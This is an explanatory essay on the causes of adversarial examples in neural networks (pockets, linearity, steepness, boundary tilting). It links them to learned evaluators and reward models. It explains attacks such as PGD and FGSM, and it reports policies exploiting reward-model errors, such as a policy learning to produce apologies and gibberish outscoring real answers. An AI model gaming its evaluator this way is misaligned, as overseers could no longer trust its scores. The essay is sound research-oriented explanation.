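# Why neural networks have adversarial examples, and whether a better-trained evaluator could have none

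## Adversarial examples, learned evaluators and what it would mean to have no adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although a person would judge it the same as before. The best-known cases involve images. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a cat that a neural network labels correctly, then a second picture that looks essentially the same to a person but that the network labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

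Carlini himself says that nobody gains anything by making an image classifier label a cat as guacamole, but researchers have since found similar failures in language models, robot controllers and Go programs. They still disagree about the cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) revisits the question for a standard type of image network, more than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples. The disagreement matters in practice because developers now use neural networks to evaluate the work of other neural networks, and a system in training can learn to exploit its evaluator's mistakes.

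### The 2013 discovery

An image classifier receives each picture as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 grey-scale images, is a list of 784 brightness values, so we can treat it as a point in a 784-dimensional space, called the input space. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where its output switches from one class to another. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) defines an input's margin as its shortest distance to that surface.

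Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that these margins could be absurdly small. They took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they used a numerical optimiser that finds approximate solutions. It succeeded on every image they tried, for every network: small digit classifiers, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube frames. In one set of altered photographs, AlexNet labelled every picture an ostrich.

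Random noise had a much weaker effect. On the digits, adversarial changes of roughly 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

The errors also carried over from one network to another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial examples for a network trained on one half and amplified the changes to 0.1 per pixel. These fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, while random noise of the same size fooled it 2.7% of the time. (Without the amplification the figure was only 5.9%, so transfer was real but far from complete.)

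A second group arrived at much the same attack from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied whether an attacker could get a malicious PDF past a trained detector. Their attack starts from a malicious file and uses gradient descent to lower the detector's score, staying within a fixed distance of the original. Against a linear detector, adding 5 to 10 keywords to the file was almost always enough. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack no slope to follow. Most of that protection disappeared once the attack included a term favouring files that resembled legitimate ones.

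People had been fooling spam filters for years before 2013. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the first publication on such attacks to 2004. Researchers were surprised in 2013 by how little an attacker had to change, and that ordinary image recognition had the weakness too.

The networks did well on new images, so they must have separated the classes somehow. Yet every image was a tiny step away from an input the network put in a different class. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe the classes as seemingly "both well-separated and intersecting everywhere". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts".

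### Distances, gradients and the standard attack

Most work uses one of two norms to measure how small a change is. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a digit has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white has a size of 1 in both. An attacker can therefore change every pixel slightly under an L-infinity limit, or change a few pixels a lot under an L2 limit.

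Neither norm tracks human perception very well. Tanay and Griffin point out that the L-infinity norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to that change repeated across the whole picture. The limit also has to be small enough that correct classification is still possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier could be robust to such an attack.

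Most of the input space contains nothing recognisable. An image made of 784 random brightness values looks like television static. Real digits occupy a thin part of the space, which researchers call the data manifold. Within it, images can vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, such as by slanting a stroke, thickening it or closing a loop. Slanting a 3 moves it along the manifold (an on-manifold change), while adding faint speckle moves it off the manifold (an off-manifold change). Several of the explanations disagree about whether adversarial examples result from on-manifold or off-manifold changes.

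The attacker's main tool is the input gradient, the direction and rate at which a model's output changes most as the input changes. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights while the images stay fixed. An attack uses the same machinery the other way round, with the weights fixed and the pixels free. The standard version is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues write as a repeated update:

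xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, which rises as the network, with weights θ, gives less probability to the correct label y. The attack starts from a random point within the permitted distance ε of the original image. It uses the gradient of the loss to move each pixel up or down by a small step α, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and the cycle repeats. The fast gradient sign method, associated with the linearity hypothesis, takes just one step. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and α to 0.01 and ran 40 steps.

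To check whether such an attack gets stuck and misses much worse inputs nearby, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest available attack of a stated size. The word "available" matters. Mądry and colleagues hardened a network by adversarial training, that is, by training it on fresh adversarial examples with correct labels, and then attacked it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, its accuracy fell as the attack improved:

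| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Proving that no adversarial example exists takes a different kind of argument. Szegedy and colleagues gave an early one, which bounds how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs and multiplies the bounds. If the product is small enough, no small change to the input can change the network's answer. For AlexNet, the bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

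### The first explanation: pockets

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that the misclassified points form "pockets" of extremely low probability, so a test set would almost never contain one. The pockets would also be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one would lie close to virtually every test image.

Tanay and Griffin used a toy classifier to show that it is at least logically possible for a classifier to have perfect test accuracy and still have adversarial examples near every input. Their classifier labels real numbers as positive or negative, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A real number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's test accuracy is perfect. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number, so every input has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it.

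This explanation resolves the apparent contradiction and fits the finding that random noise has so little effect, but it doesn't explain why training would produce a rule as odd as the one in the toy example. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks, but this only shows that a network *could* contain pockets. It doesn't explain why gradient descent would produce them, and even less why two networks trained on separate data would have some of them in the same places.

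The analogy also fails if taken literally. Standard neural networks compute continuous functions, so a network that clearly favours the wrong label at one point also favours it throughout a small ball around that point. The errors must therefore fill regions with some volume. Serban and colleagues report that Gu and Rigazio later measured the pockets and found them relatively large and locally continuous. Gu and Rigazio blamed the training objective or method, which would leave room for a fix. The pockets hypothesis alone doesn't explain how pockets arise, so it gives no basis for predicting whether they can be removed.

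### Why optimising against an evaluator resembles an attack

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score or judge things. Examples include a value network, which estimates how good a game position is, and a language model that judges another model's answers. The most important example here is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer they prefer. A language model (the "policy") then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

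PGD holds a network fixed and searches for an input that maximises the loss, much as reinforcement learning usually holds the reward model fixed and searches for text that maximises the score. Neither search uses the intended standard. Suppose the score of an answer y is R(y) = V(y) + e(y), where V is the score the intended standard would give and e is the reward model's error. Maximising R favours answers with high e as much as those with high V.

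Simply choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers that the evaluator overrates. Suppose all the candidate answers are equally good, and the evaluator's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The top scorer out of 100 will have an error of about 2.5σ on average, and the top scorer out of a million about 4.9σ. These figures probably understate the problem, because real errors are not independent and a policy that learns from its scores searches far more efficiently than random sampling.

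Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that such a system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". The research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, notes that the adversary may be a fairly stupid optimisation process such as stochastic gradient descent, the routine method for training networks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to produce apologies persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed.

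Unlike an image attacker, an optimiser does not have to stay close to an ordinary input. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour, but this is a soft limit that they choose themselves. For evaluators, it therefore makes sense to define an adversarial input more broadly, as any input whose score is far from what the intended standard would give it, whether or not it resembles an ordinary input.

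### Three standards

"No adversarial inputs" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

An evaluator meets the *nearby standard* if no wrongly scored input lies within a stated small distance of an ordinary input. Tanay and Griffin describe a problem where an ordinary linear classifier meets it. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An image reaches the decision boundary only when its right half is turned mid-grey, at which point a person would also be unsure of the class.

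An evaluator meets the *everywhere standard* only if it scores no input wrongly, including nonsense. The half-noise classifier fails because it has to answer "black" or "white" even when given a photograph of a dog. Reward models fail too. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found optimised gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Biggio and colleagues had already given a reason to expect such failures: the training objective does little to constrain a model's score where there are no training data.

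The *search standard* is more forgiving. Wrongly scored inputs may exist, as long as a stated amount of search does not find them. Computer security mostly relies on this standard. FAR.AI observes that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would give a remote attacker full control, but that most attackers cannot find one. KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines a neural evaluator with look-ahead search, failed a search standard set at less than 14% of the computation used to train it. With that budget, FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo. Mądry and colleagues compare limits on an attacker's methods to cryptography, which assumes an adversary with bounded computing power.

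An evaluator that meets the everywhere standard also meets the other two. One that meets only the nearby standard may still fail on inputs far from ordinary ones, which is a serious gap if a policy can reach those inputs.

A constant function, which gives every input the same label or score, also passes the nearby standard if one tests only whether small changes alter the answer. Training can produce such a function by accident. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every input. Measuring robust accuracy reveals this failure, because a constant classifier gets only 10% on a test with ten equally common classes. Any of the three standards is useful only if the evaluator also scores ordinary inputs accurately.

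At the other extreme is the intended standard itself, the function V. It makes no errors by definition, so it meets all three. (V is not the same as a human grader's verdict. FAR.AI raises the possibility that people have adversarial examples too, which are just harder to find.) An evaluator without adversarial inputs therefore exists as a mathematical function, but it is an open question whether training can reach it or get close enough. A finite set of examples determines the right scores only for those examples. Scores for all other inputs depend on how the network and the training procedure generalize, and the explanations disagree about how that happens.

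## The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. The pockets explanation, published a year earlier, was that adversarial examples came from the non-linearity of deep networks. The linearity argument starts with a single linear unit and doesn't require a deep network.

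### Adding up small changes

A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product w·x. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The best strategy is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε, so the change is η = ε·sign(w). Every input now moves the total in the same direction. If the weights have an average size of m, the total changes by

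w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

The L-infinity size of the change stays at ε as the number of inputs n grows, but its effect grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ε can be smaller than the precision of the data. Storing an image at 8 bits per pixel discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not depend on them.

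Random noise has a much weaker effect because most of it cancels out. A colour photograph 224 pixels on each side contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight has the same size m and ε is 0.007. The attacker can then move the unit by 0.007 × 150,528 × m, or about 1,054m. Adding or subtracting 0.007 at random typically moves it by 0.007 × √150,528 × m, or about 2.7m. The attacker's change is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 388. If the weights instead follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 310. This explains why random noise did so little in Szegedy and colleagues' tests.

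### The fast gradient sign method

Designers of deep networks favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are nonlinear. The most common such component is the ReLU, which passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into many regions and the network computes a linear function within each. Maxout networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in most of their experiments, are also piecewise linear.

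If a network is nearly linear around an image x, a tangent plane approximates its loss:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇ₓL(x).

This is the linear unit again, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best change within the L-infinity limit is therefore

η = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x)),

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a slow numerical optimiser for every image.

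For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. After the attack, with ε set to 0.25, it got 99% of the digits wrong. (Pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits after a change of this size.)

They then compared softmax regression, a maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network on all ten digits. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, is the most linear of the three. The RBF network is non-linear by design. It stores a typical point for each class, and its confidence in a class falls off exponentially with the squared distance from that point.

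The same three classifiers also received images of random Gaussian noise, which contain no digit. Giving any digit a probability above 0.5 counted as an error.

| Classifier | Error after attack, ε = 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong | Error on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
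| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | – |

The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits. But its average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on its mistakes, and a system that rejected low-confidence answers would have caught nearly all of those mistakes.

The same argument explains the noise results. A linear function becomes more extreme the further we move from the training data, so a network made of linear parts gives confident answers in places where it has learned nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no errors on Gaussian noise, without reducing its accuracy on digits. But changing a noise image by a single gradient step still fooled the network.

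A learned evaluator could fail the everywhere standard in the same way. If its score rises roughly linearly in some direction, the score keeps rising as inputs move further in that direction, even when they no longer make sense.

The success of the fast gradient sign method supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than it first appears to. It shows that the slope at the image is a good guide to where the errors lie, but the network's output can curve considerably in that direction and the perturbed image can still cross the decision boundary.

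### Why attacks transfer

The idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets of the input space did not explain why two networks would make the same mistakes. If networks are nearly linear, the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a digit along a fixed direction, varying the size of the change, ε, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The scores for the ten classes changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. Any sufficiently large change that points broadly along the gradient should therefore fool the network, and an attack on one model will work on another if their gradients are similar.

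Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the gradients are similar because all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Learning algorithms generalise, so networks trained on different halves of a dataset end up with similar weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linearity hypothesis by giving the maxout network's adversarial examples to the other two classifiers. When both models were wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The hypothesis predicts this difference. However, 54.3% is also far above the one in nine expected if wrong answers were spread evenly, even though the RBF network was meant to be the non-linear model. They infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so any two classifiers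 would tend to confuse them in the same way.

Shared weaknesses would also explain why averaging several models helps little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed against the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those designed against one member.

### Does the activation grow too?

Tanay and Griffin found the dot-product argument unconvincing because the unit's ordinary activation w·x grows with n, as the attacker's effect εmn does. If both grow at the same rate, the attacker's share of the total stays the same and larger images are no easier to attack.

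To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, filling in the new pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. They trained a linear support vector machine, another linear classifier, on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a change with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel for both, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

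Whether the objection holds depends on how closely the weights match the image. Let s be the typical size of a pixel value, measured from mid-grey. If the weights form a template of the image, positive where it is bright and negative where it is dark, the terms of w·x all have the same sign and the activation is about msn. The attacker's share is then ε/s for any n, as Tanay and Griffin say. If the weights' signs are unrelated to the image, most of the terms cancel, as they do for random noise, and the activation is only about ms√n. The attacker's share is then ε√n/s, which grows with n. For a photograph of 150,528 pixel values with s = 0.5, the attacker can cancel the activation with an ε of about 0.0013, a third of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

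Tanay and Griffin's classifier is close to the template case. They observe that its weights look like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, and that the changes needed to fool it are easy to see. They take this as a sign that linear classifiers on digits have a different and weaker problem than deep networks on photographs, where the changes look like faint noise.

Enlarged digits are also a poor test of the effect of dimension, because interpolated pixels add almost no independent information. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a precise version of this. If each pixel of a digit is replaced with a b-by-b block of copies, a classifier can average each block and then apply whatever rule worked best on the small image. A change of L2 size bε to the large image changes the averages by at most ε in L2 size, so the large image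 is exactly as defensible as the small one.

Shafahi and colleagues found, however, that ordinary training produced neural networks that were much easier to fool on digits enlarged by copying pixels. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found the same when they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs in the same way from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256. Accuracy did not change, but the networks' gradients and vulnerability both increased with image size.

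A likely reason is that only the sum of the weights on a block of copies affects how a network treats real images. The individual weights can differ widely without affecting the training loss, and an attacker can exploit the differences by changing each copy separately. A support vector machine builds its weights out of the training images, so it gives nearly equal weights to neighbouring pixels. A neural network starts from random weights, and ordinary training does little to even them out.

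Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the arithmetic of the original argument. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the typical weight size, m, as fixed while n grows. In practice, developers give a unit with n inputs random starting weights of typical size 1/√n, so that signals stay a similar size as they pass through the layers. The attacker's effect is then ε × (1/√n) × n = ε√n. The weights would have to shrink as fast as 1/n to remove the dependence on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n rule for a wide class of ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of architecture, and found in experiments that it still held after training.

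The pattern also holds for real high-resolution photographs, which contain detail that copied pixels don't. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. At higher resolutions, a smaller average change per pixel was enough to fool the networks, including adversarially trained ones. The researchers did not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

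Dimension cannot be the only factor, though. Shafahi and colleagues compared images of digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 numbers each) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 numbers each). Both datasets have ten classes, but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training.

### Networks with random weights

The reply to Tanay and Griffin assumed that the weights are unrelated to the image. That assumption is exactly true of a network before training, and researchers have proved a series of theorems about its consequences.

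*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) explains clearly how near-linearity produces adversarial examples. Suppose the classifier's answer is the sign of a function f. If f is linear, moving the input x a distance of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ in the right direction brings the output to zero, and moving it slightly further reverses the answer. With random weights and a d-dimensional input, |f(x)| is typically about ‖∇f(x)‖·‖x‖/√d, so the distance needed is only about ‖x‖/√d. The same reasoning works for a non-linear function if its gradient hardly changes over that distance.

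*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved the first theorem for networks with many layers, but it required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues replaced that condition with a much milder one. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a very deep random network computes a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples but can't classify anything.

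Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, extended the results to convolutional networks, the standard type for images. The following year, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* brought the distance down to about ‖x‖/√d, essentially the smallest possible, for networks of fixed depth with smooth activations. The proof has three steps:

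1. The output is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has a length of at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign must change. The paper also proves that a single gradient step of constant length is enough.

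The third step is the linearity hypothesis in mathematical form, but Daniely's 2025 proof shows that near-linearity is not essential, because it relies on symmetry instead. A random first layer treats all rotations of the input alike. If the network's output also changes sign whenever its input does, the network gives each of its two answers on half of all rotations of the input. In high dimensions, almost every point lies close to the edge of any region that fills half the space, so nearly every input is close to one that gets the other answer. The result holds for networks of this kind at any depth.

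These theorems cover only random networks. A random network has learned nothing, so neither of its answers is more correct than the other. Bartlett and colleagues say they do not know whether trained networks stay nearly linear and have adversarial examples for the same reason.

### Counting the linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested trained networks directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a straight line through input space can be divided at the points where some unit switches on or off, and the network is exactly linear between consecutive points. Their algorithm finds all the pieces without sampling, usually within seconds.

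Lines drawn from test images to adversarial versions made with the fast gradient sign method crossed many of the network's linear pieces. If the hypothesis were literally true, an image and its adversarial example would lie on the same piece. In the ordinarily trained networks with reported ratios, lines in the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as lines in a random direction.

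Counting pieces can overstate how nonlinear a network is, as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, because a curve made of a thousand short segments can be almost straight if each has nearly the same slope as the last. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece along the path of the attack. The average error was more than 250%, so the tangent plane that the fast gradient sign method relies on described the network poorly over the distance of the attack.

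They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, which means they were more linear than ordinary networks. If excessive linearity caused adversarial examples, they should have been less linear. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) had earlier reported a result that also counts against the hypothesis. On MNIST, logistic regression seemed no more susceptible to adversarial examples than a deep convolutional network, although logistic regression is much more linear.

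So excessive linearity does not explain adversarial examples in general. Linearity is enough to produce them when the weights are badly matched to the data, but ordinary networks are not especially linear around their adversarial examples, and as networks are made more linear, they also seem to become more robust.

### Too steep

The remaining idea is that the output changes too fast. The half-noise classifier described earlier is linear but has no nearby adversarial examples, because its slope is gentle compared with the gap between its classes. The useful quantity is the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, the distance x would have to move for a linear function to change its answer.

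There is fairly good evidence that steep gradients make networks vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences at different strengths, then attacked them with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever defence had produced it. This result may be compatible with Sotoudeh and Thakur's 250% error, although the two seem to conflict. A gradient can predict well over very short distances and badly over longer ones, and a network with a steep gradient at one point probably has steep gradients nearby, even if they point in other directions.

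One possible remedy for this steepness is to penalize large gradients in the training loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small ε, this is equivalent to training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. In their experiments, gradient penalties and adversarial training gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

A gentle slope at the image is not enough if the function steepens just beyond it. Local-linearity regularisation deals with this by also penalising departures from the tangent plane. For any permitted change δ,

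L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ,

where γ is the largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane within the permitted distance. A gradient penalty reduces the second term, and a local-linearity penalty reduces γ. If all three terms are small, no permitted change can raise the loss by much. In this setting linearity is an advantage, since it makes the slope at the image a reliable guide to everything nearby. A penalty on γ alone would not help, because a steep plane is perfectly linear.

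The absolute size of a network's weights is a poor measure of its steepness. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports controlled experiments intended to test linearity, in which small networks were trained on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked with the fast gradient sign method. Stronger weight decay made the networks less confident in their wrong answers, but the accuracy curves kept crossing, so there was no clear effect on the number of errors. Shrinking every weight does not make a network less linear, and it reduces the ordinary activation along with the slope, so confidence can fall while the distance to the decision boundary stays about the same.

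Li and colleagues then varied other suspected causes. Ordinary classifiers must give probabilities that add up to 1, so ruling out one class raises the others. Removing this constraint lowered confidence, but the network was less accurate than the ordinary one under stronger attacks. Replacing the final linear layer with units that respond to distance, similar to those in an RBF network, helped more. Accuracy levelled off well above that of the ordinary networks, and confidence kept falling as the attack grew. But they chose a weak attack to bring out such contrasts, and a stronger one might erase part of the gain.

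In their most informative experiment, they kept the architecture and image size fixed and trained networks to distinguish three different sets of eleven classes: photo-editing styles, ordinary objects and bands of brightness. The classifier of brightness bands was the most robust and the classifier of styles the least. Robustness increased with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. Steepness therefore depends partly on what the network has to learn. If two classes differ only by faint features, any accurate classifier must respond strongly to small changes.

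In a sense, calling a network "too steep" barely explains its adversarial examples, since a network that has them is steep almost by definition. We also need to know where the steepness comes from. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace it to the random starting weights, and they found that training removes it only near the training data. As training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Away from the training data, the networks seemed to return towards their initial steepness.

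### Easy to train, easy to perturb

The linearity hypothesis does not imply that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can stay constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, including functions that are robust to small changes in the input. The theorem does not show whether training will find such a function, and ordinary training does not optimize for robustness.

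Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that it would be hard to find a model that both fits its data well and resists adversarial examples. They tried several deeper models with RBF-like units, and every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack fitted even its training data badly. In their view, "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb", though they hoped that better optimisation methods would eventually remove this conflict.

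Later evidence weakens their reason, since robust networks turned out to be more linear, but a version of the conflict remains. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the standard starting weights are incompatible with small gradients, and that making the weights smaller would shrink the signal so much as it passed through a deep network that training would be impossible. Their gradient penalties reduced vulnerability, but accuracy fell quickly once the penalty passed a certain strength. For a learned evaluator, the prediction is that a deep network can represent one that meets the nearby standard, but that the training methods that most easily produce an accurate evaluator will tend to produce one that does not meet it.

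## Boundary tilting

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed an alternative to the linearity hypothesis: a classifier may be too steep because its decision boundary is tilted toward the data. A boundary that cuts across the data manifold can separate two classes well, but it also extends beyond the manifold and may run almost parallel to the data at a very small distance. A small step in the right direction then crosses the boundary. A random step in a high-dimensional space almost never points that way, which would explain why random noise has so little effect.

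A flat boundary can lie close to the data in this way, so adversarial examples don't require the non-linear pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. But a flat boundary can also lie far from the data, so whether a linear classifier has adversarial examples should depend on the angle of its boundary.

### Mirror images and the deviation angle

In the half-noise problem described earlier, the right half of an image is black in one class and white in the other. If an attacker pushes a black-sided image past the grey midpoint until the linear classifier is as confident in "white" as it was in "black", the result is an ordinary white-sided image, which Tanay and Griffin call the mirror image.

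Suppose a linear classifier has a weight vector c of length 1 and an offset c₀. Its score for an image x, d(x) = x·c + c₀, is then the signed distance from x to the boundary, and the mirror image is

m(x) = x − 2d(x)c.

Tanay and Griffin's strict condition for having no adversarial examples is that classes I and J mirror each other, so m(I) = J and m(J) = I. This is stricter than a standard that counts only nearby examples, because a mirror image that belongs to neither class counts as adversarial even if the change is large and obvious.

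If the condition holds, reflecting the average image i of class I across the boundary gives the average image j of class J. The boundary must therefore be the plane halfway between i and j, at right angles to the line joining them. This is the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each image the label of the closer average. So at most one linear classifier can satisfy the condition for a given pair of classes. Usually none does, because real classes are rarely mirror images of each other.

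Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples by its deviation angle δ, the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, give a simple reason for this choice. If the two classes are equally large, the average distance from the data to the boundary (counting misclassified images as negative) is

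½ ‖j − i‖ cos δ.

This distance is greatest when δ is zero, and it shrinks to nothing as δ approaches a right angle.

### How far a boundary can tilt

To classify most of a class correctly, a classifier needs a boundary more than about one standard deviation from the class average, measured at right angles to the boundary. The boundary can therefore be very close to the average only if it is tilted so that the data hardly vary in that perpendicular direction.

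Tanay and Griffin worked out how little such a lean affects the classifier's answers. Let z be a direction of low variance, and let θ be the boundary's inclination along it. At θ = 0 the classifier ignores z, and at a right angle it uses nothing else. Let v be the variance of the data along z, and V their variance along the other direction that the classifier uses. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, the share of points that change class when the inclination goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

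(1/π) [ arctan(√(v/V) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v/V) · tan θ₁) ].

In the paper's worked example, v/V is one in a million and the boundary tilts from 9° to 81°, or from 10% to 90% of a right angle. The square root of v/V is 0.001, and the tangents of the two angles are about 0.158 and 6.31. Multiplying each tangent by 0.001 and taking the arctangent gives about 0.00016 and 0.00631 radians. Dividing the difference by π gives 0.00196, so only about 0.2% of the points change class.

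If z is also at right angles to the line between the two averages, the same tilt makes the average distance to the boundary 6.3 times smaller, since cos δ falls in proportion to cos θ. An attacker then needs far smaller changes to the input, while accuracy on a test set would barely differ. If the data had no variance along z, the tilt would not change the class assigned to any point.

### Overfitting as the cause

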